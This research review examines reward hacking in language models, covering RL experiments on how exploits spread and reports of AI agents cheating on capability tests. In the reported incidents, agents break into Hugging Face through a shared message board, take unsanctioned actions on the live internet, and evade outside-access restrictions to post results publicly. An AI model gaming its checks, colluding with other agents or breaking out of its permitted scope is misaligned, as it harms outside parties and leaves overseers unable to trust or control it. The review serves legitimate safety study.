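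How quickly an exploit spreads also depends on whether the model can improve its score honestly. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model had to write text that followed several rules, and the hidden word was "silver". When the visible part of the score required the model to satisfy every rule, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" reached half of the responses in 38 steps. When seven rules counted separately, so that the model could improve gradually, this took 77 steps. On a task the model could already do perfectly, it took 47 steps. The advantage formula explains this pattern, because when honest attempts all fail or all pass, only the exploit creates differences in score.

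An instruction not to write about metals made "silver" spread faster, in 41 steps instead of 64. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals may have made the word more likely, which would be a salience effect. The same instruction also sped up the exploit in a model three times as large, but both differences are small and seem to come from single runs.

### Knowledge from documents, behaviour from rewards

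In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in the company's own environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI, reports that Anthropic's models learned about exploits from synthetic documents or from the prompt. Reinforcement learning then made them reward hack, and they went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The documents alone had not increased such misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, adds that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover exploits without documents or hints, as the sampling calculation would predict for very improbable exploits.

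Golechha and colleagues could not use Claude or Anthropic's environments, so they trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three flaws in the grading. They gave the models about 70,000 documents describing the exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, these models mentioned the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of their answers, compared with 0% to 7% for models without the documents. But they used the exploits extremely rarely when they worked on programming problems without hints, and the original models never used them.

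The documents had therefore given the models know-how and raised the exploits' probability from apparently zero to slightly above zero. Reinforcement learning then made reward hacking common in both Olmo models, but neither GPT-OSS model learned it. To make hacking common even in the Olmo models, the researchers had to use harder problems and encourage exploration, partly by comparing more attempts at each problem. Comparing more attempts gives a rare exploit more chances to appear alongside honest attempts that fail.

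All four models learned to use the exploits when the prompt described them during reinforcement learning, even though the prompt also told the models not to use them. A model is probably far more likely to sample an exploit described in its prompt than one described only in a document it read earlier.

Yudelson and Ivanov used no documents or hints, yet GPT-OSS-120B and another large open model, Kimi K2.5, found exploits fairly easily. The researchers used more varied environments and a curriculum that encouraged exploration. GPT-OSS-120B had failed to learn exploits in the other study even after reading about them, so for this model the training environment seems to have mattered more than the documents.

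The two groups also disagree with Anthropic about what else a model learns from exploits. In one test, one of Golechha et al.'s Olmo models framed a colleague in 65% of runs, but misbehaviour was inconsistent across tests and models. Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no misbehaviour beyond reward hacking. They think their models acquired a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then gave up.

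### Telling the model that the exploit is acceptable

Yudelson and Ivanov list inoculation prompting among the methods that prevented wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's study. This method presents the exploit as acceptable during training. The model can then use the exploit without disobeying anyone, so it is less likely to learn that it is the kind of assistant that cheats.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the prompt moves the trigger for the bad behaviour outside ordinary conditions, which breaks its connection with deployment. Training raises P(h | c) for contexts that include the permission. It should change P(h | c) less for other contexts, though how much less depends on how far the model generalises from contexts with the permission to those without it.

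Experiments with supervised training support this. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a small Qwen model entirely on solutions that exploited the tests. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model later exploited tests less often and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without the request. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before training. Instructions unrelated to reward hacking worked much worse, so the content of the instruction mattered, not just the extra text.

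The reinforcement learning results are weaker. *Steering RL Training* found only modest protection against learning to reward hack, with large differences between runs and some loss of programming performance. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on one Olmo model and describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's. Some of the worst misbehaviour occurred with prompts meant to inoculate the model. It learned exploits soonest when the prompt asked for them and latest when the prompt forbade them. Permitting an exploit can therefore limit what else the model learns from it, but also make the exploit easier to learn.

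Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse by adding a warning, partway through training, that reward hacking was a sign of a dangerous, broken model. If models learn from using an exploit that they are disobedient, the warning should have made them behave worse in other ways. Exploits became less common for a while and then returned, but behaviour in the other tests hardly changed. The models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it.

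### Know-how at successive checkpoints

Beigi and colleagues tracked both know-how and exploits while training Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete test suite. They call the know-how PRIME, short for "proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation". At each checkpoint they asked the model their three direct questions about the same set of finished solutions, and two other language models rated every answer from 0 to 5.

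Scores for judging correctness crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, scores for predicting the checker at step 47, and scores for explaining the exploit at step 103. The exploit rate reached a sustained 25% at about step 164 and levelled off near 65%. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12% as exploits became more common.

For the first of these scores, raters rewarded a clear, well-supported judgement without checking it against test results, so a confident mistake could score highly. At step 40, after this score had crossed the threshold, the model still described 82% of a fixed set of exploits as correct solutions. By step 200, it described 14% that way and acknowledged that 74% were incorrect. The early rise in the score may therefore show that the model had become more willing to give a verdict, not that its verdicts were accurate.

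The order also doesn't show that the model understood exploits before it used any. Exploits became frequent at step 164, but the model had already submitted one at step 40, thinking it was correct. At step 140, it submitted the same type of exploit while stating that the exploit failed the task but would pass the tests. A few rewarded exploits could have taught the model the explanation it gave at step 140. EleutherAI's apparently accidental early exploits fit this account.

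Direct questions are still useful here, because reinforcement learning can lead a model to give an answer that doesn't match its reasoning. When Golechha and colleagues trained models with a KL penalty, which keeps a model's probabilities close to their earlier values, the models often reasoned about an honest solution and then submitted an exploit. They ran too few comparisons to be sure the penalty was the cause.

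Models also reason about the checker outside such experiments. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a late reinforcement learning checkpoint followed a hint about how to gain reward more often than an early one. The late checkpoint did not follow the hint when the quantity was called a cost or a loss. Training had apparently made words about reward a stronger cue for the exploit.

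### Whether know-how forecasts exploits

Beigi and colleagues claim that know-how predicts exploits before they become common. They combined the three ratings into one measure, the share of exploits in a fixed set for which the model scored at least 4 on every question. Among checkpoints with an exploit rate below 5%, the rate twenty steps later was about 5% for those with little know-how and 37% for those with the most. This difference could not have been predicted from the current exploit rate alone.

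However, know-how and exploits both increase during training. A checkpoint with more know-how is probably a later one, and so closer to the point where exploits become common. The number of training steps might therefore predict the rise in exploits almost as well as know-how does. A fairer test would compare checkpoints from different runs at the same step.

The forecast also assumes that training continues to reward exploits. When the researchers switched to the complete tests at about step 180, the exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the know-how score stayed at about 0.73.

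When the researchers restored the flawed tests, exploits returned to 25% in 22 steps, whereas the original run took 164 steps to reach that rate. They link this to the know-how that remained. But at a rate of 3%, a batch of 64 attempts would contain about two exploits, so training could reward them immediately. A better comparison would be the number of steps the original run took to go from 3% to 25%.

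Other models show that know-how doesn't determine the exploit rate even when the reward stays the same:

| Model and training | Know-how score | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, flawed tests | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, flawed tests | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion, flawed tests | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion, flawed tests | 0.82 | 0.48 |
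| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion, after the switch to complete tests | 0.73 | 0.03 |

The three Qwen models trained on flawed tests support the claim, but the Llama model had the highest know-how score and the same exploit rate as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Beigi and colleagues suggest that Llama's earlier safety training partly suppressed exploits. Llama may also be better at recognising exploits than at producing them, since the questions included finished solutions. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Llama models were much worse than Qwen models at finding exploits when asked to.

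There is some evidence that know-how contributes to exploits. When Beigi and colleagues removed the activation directions associated with know-how, the exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while programming ability without a checker barely changed. The model also produced fewer partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, and more of its attempts failed outright. These directions seem to help the model satisfy a checker through legitimate solutions as well as exploits.

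### Models that hardly learned to reward hack

EleutherAI, a research group, had trouble getting models to reward hack. The researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and included hints in the descriptions so that models could work out the exploits. They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many variations, including several attempts with feedback. The models learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Even the slow rise in apparent exploits came partly from genuine attempts at a solution that were faulty but passed weak tests.

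The researchers then trained models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. The two models had similar know-how by this measure, but the same examples changed their unprompted behaviour very differently.

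This could explain why reinforcement learning failed. If Qwen 3 rarely proposes exploits unless asked, training has few to reward, and a model that doesn't generalise from one kind of exploit to another must find each kind separately. Suppose each exploit works on one problem in 26, and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proposing it in each attempt at those problems. In 64,000 attempts spread evenly over the problems, a particular exploit has about a 22% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 99.8% if it worked on every problem.

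Beigi et al. and Golechha et al. used only three families of exploit that could work across many problems, which makes learning much easier. The earlier success with Qwen2.5-Coder is therefore compatible with EleutherAI's result, although the models and training methods also differed. Yudelson and Ivanov show that a wide range of exploits does not always prevent learning. A model that fails to learn exploits in one environment may still learn them in another.

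### Exploits without training on the task

Some models take unintended routes in tasks they have not practised. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) made text versions of a set of gridworlds, which are small maps of squares on which an agent moves. The agent collects an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. In the boat race, the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow instead.

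In another gridworld, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designer wants the agent to avoid it either way. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 28.1, but its hidden reward averaged 13.4. All the models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they probably hadn't understood the supervisor's role and weren't deliberately taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

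The prompts didn't state the goal or explain what earned reward, which makes it harder to call these routes deliberate exploits. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. A version of the model that reasons at length scored 48.4 without that instruction, so the missing goal explains only part of the failure.

These large models had probably also undergone reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as code and mathematics. Smaller Qwen2.5 models scored near the minimum before training and showed no comparable gap between the two rewards, but the gap appeared after reinforcement learning on the observed reward. In the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22, while their hidden reward ended near zero.

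The sampling calculation applies to honest solutions too. The models found the back-and-forth movement almost immediately and never sampled a full lap, so training could reward only the exploit. In the gridworld with the supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration made a model try more routes at first, but it settled on the shortcut once it found it.

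## What reports from real evaluations and deployments show

Developers and testing organisations also find exploits by accident, while measuring what a model can do or using it for their own work. Their reports show what agents do with real software and real targets, but usually lack the comparisons that make an experiment easy to interpret.

### Cheating on capability tests

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, described an early case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, it did so in roughly 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

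The model was the same on both sets, so the difference must come from the tasks or the way METR ran them. METR says o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have primed o3 to think of bypassing it. The visible code could therefore have both supplied know-how and raised salience. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software on the two sets to connect the model to its tools.

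After o3 produced a plan to hack one task, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intentions. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10, so it could evidently tell what the user wanted, at least when asked. On some other tasks, it reliably claimed that its hacks were what the user wanted.

METR also measured o3's proposal distribution directly, though on a small scale, by varying the prompt on one task and counting how often the model's first response contained a plan to hack. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences, o3 still planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. METR also thinks the scenario probably still looked obviously artificial to the model.

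These were separate runs by single agents, and METR mentions no disabled safeguards. OpenAI's usage filter was evidently on, because it sometimes blocked prompts, which METR then had to rerun.

A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. It gave no rate, but its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

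Discarding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks, so the model must have tried to cheat in every run on them. This fits the evidence that harder tasks lead to more exploits, although a long task also gives an agent more opportunities to cheat. METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect the rate of cheating.

In cybersecurity test results that AISI published in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counted any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the goal as cheating. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, unlike o3 in METR's ten trials. The models, the tasks and probably the questions differed, so this difference is not evidence of a trend.

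### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

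The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of those joined the attack.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous security work) switched off. Wijk and colleagues think these filters would probably have stopped many of the actions in the attack.

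The participation rate depends heavily on which agents we count. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack. Over 90% joined among the 533 that, when it began, had already spent at least four hours on the board with others looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, only 3.5% of them took part, and the share would be smaller if it launched more. Of these rates, the share of all launched agents is closest to the risk from starting one more agent in the same conditions.

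#### How much the benchmark's framing explains

The agents were assigned to break into software, so attack methods were bound to come up. In the controlled experiments, even calling an ordinary programming task a capture-the-flag contest made one model far more likely to look for a shortcut. The benchmark's designers also estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness gives no way to reach the flag. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

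But the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this limit at length. In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The framing can therefore better explain why the agents thought of attacks than why they attacked a company unrelated to the task.

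A mistaken belief about the scoring also helped turn a small exploit into a much larger one. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have just submitted the flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the grader worked.

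#### What the messages added

Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent confirmed a method that worked. The messages gave agents know-how that most had not found themselves. They also kept agents' attention on the attack, which was the subject of about 60% of the board's traffic by that afternoon, and made it look like normal practice. In the study of copied exploits, worked examples from other agents had the same three effects.

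A number of agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that they could use the board to send the others information they would never use themselves. An agent working alone would have had no reason to propose this. The messages could also restrain agents. When one agent asked for objections to emailing a dataset's owner, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped the idea.

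Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined. According to its labels, 97 agents mentioned an interest in the scorer, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned wanting to help the others. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests so readily.

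The 700 agents therefore did not make 700 independent decisions. In an invented example, each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way in alone. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If that agent posts its method and enough others copy it, about 700 agents take part. Dividing 700 by 1,200 would then overstate the chance that an agent starts an attack, giving 58% instead of 0.1%.

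### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case with much better counts. In late July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks when it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It stopped the tests and reviewed all 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

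Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined, but this doesn't show that they were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. At a rate of 1 run in 35, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no such actions in 44 runs.

This calculation assumes independent runs, but these runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

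AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

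AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting on real people, or how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

### A research task that was not about security

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

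In one example from machine-learning research, reported by IT Brief, the model was working on a benchmark and found a way to improve the result. OpenAI had told it to report results only in Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, then posted its work publicly on GitHub.

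The restrictions were switched on, and nothing about this task suggested that the point was to break through them. The account involves a single agent, with no sign that others helped it. But the context contained a second set of instructions that conflicted with OpenAI's, which gave the model a reason to look for a way out. The task was also an internal evaluation, not a customer's job, and OpenAI doesn't say how many comparable runs there were.

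Earlier models had failed to post their results and given up on that part of the task. If they were trying to get past the same restrictions, a lack of skill or persistence, rather than reluctance, kept them from making a public submission. This is a small example of why it is risky to trust a planner because it has not yet got round its safeguards.

OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It argues that tests should match the kind and length of work a model does in deployment, and reports that improving the model on these new tests also made it behave more safely in use.

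### What is missing when only the incidents are counted

A collection of incident reports shows in which contexts exploits have happened. This is P(c | h), the probability of a context given an exploit, whereas a developer needs P(h | c). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(h | c) = P(c | h) × P(h) / P(c)

Suppose nine out of ten known exploits happened during security tests. If security tests make up 1% of all runs, exploits are about 900 times as common per run in security tests as in other work. If they make up 90% of runs, exploits are equally common in both. The reports would look the same either way, because they leave out P(c), the share of all runs that take place in each context.

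The same problem affects comparisons between models. The internal research model made up 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, but it could also have made up most of the agents that OpenAI launched. Without knowing how many copies of each model OpenAI launched, we can't tell whether the research model was more prone to join the attack than GPT-5.6 Sol.

We also can't tell how much the impossible tasks contributed. Wijk and colleagues mainly analysed agents that had used the message board. To measure the effect, they would need to know how many agents with impossible tasks never looked for a way to cheat, and how many with possible tasks did.

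Reports can miss exploits as well. METR looked for reward hacking in a set of runs by an older model, both by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Together, the two methods found five hacked runs. Inspecting scores missed two of them and the model reading transcripts missed one, so METR warns that its counts may be significantly too low. For o3's runs on HCAST, METR could use only the transcript method, because honest solutions can also reach the maximum score.

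For similar reasons, a drop in reports would be hard to interpret. METR finds it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models showed far less of this behaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it.

Developers are in the best position to supply the missing run totals needed to calculate how often models propose exploits in ordinary work, because they can also count the runs in which no exploit was proposed. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction with GPT-6 Astra, whose safety tests included a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

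### Why incidents rarely separate know-how from context

A single confirmed incident shows that an agent can go from knowing about an exploit to carrying it out, but not which of the steps in between would have been different in a run where the agent didn't use the exploit.

Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs, although it had the same training in all of them, so general know-how was not enough to produce the behaviour. The runs differed in their prompts, in what earlier agents had left behind and in chance, and the published counts don't separate the effects of these differences.

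In the Hugging Face incident, know-how and context changed together. An agent that read the board learned a method, saw others using it and sometimes received an assignment, all within the same few messages. The comparison between OpenAI's long-running model and its predecessors has a different weakness, because the newer model was both more capable and more persistent.

Investigators could separate some of these influences by replaying an incident. They would stop the transcript just before the agent joined the attack and let the model continue many times from that point. They would remove only the other agents' approval from some copies of the transcript, and only the method from others. They could also add a statement that the task was impossible, or that it could be solved. The replays would have to run in a closed simulation, and investigators would need access to the model. Wijk and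 colleagues had no access to the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

Even a successful replay would not show where the tendency came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour. That question was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, and answering it would require the developer's training records as well as the transcripts.
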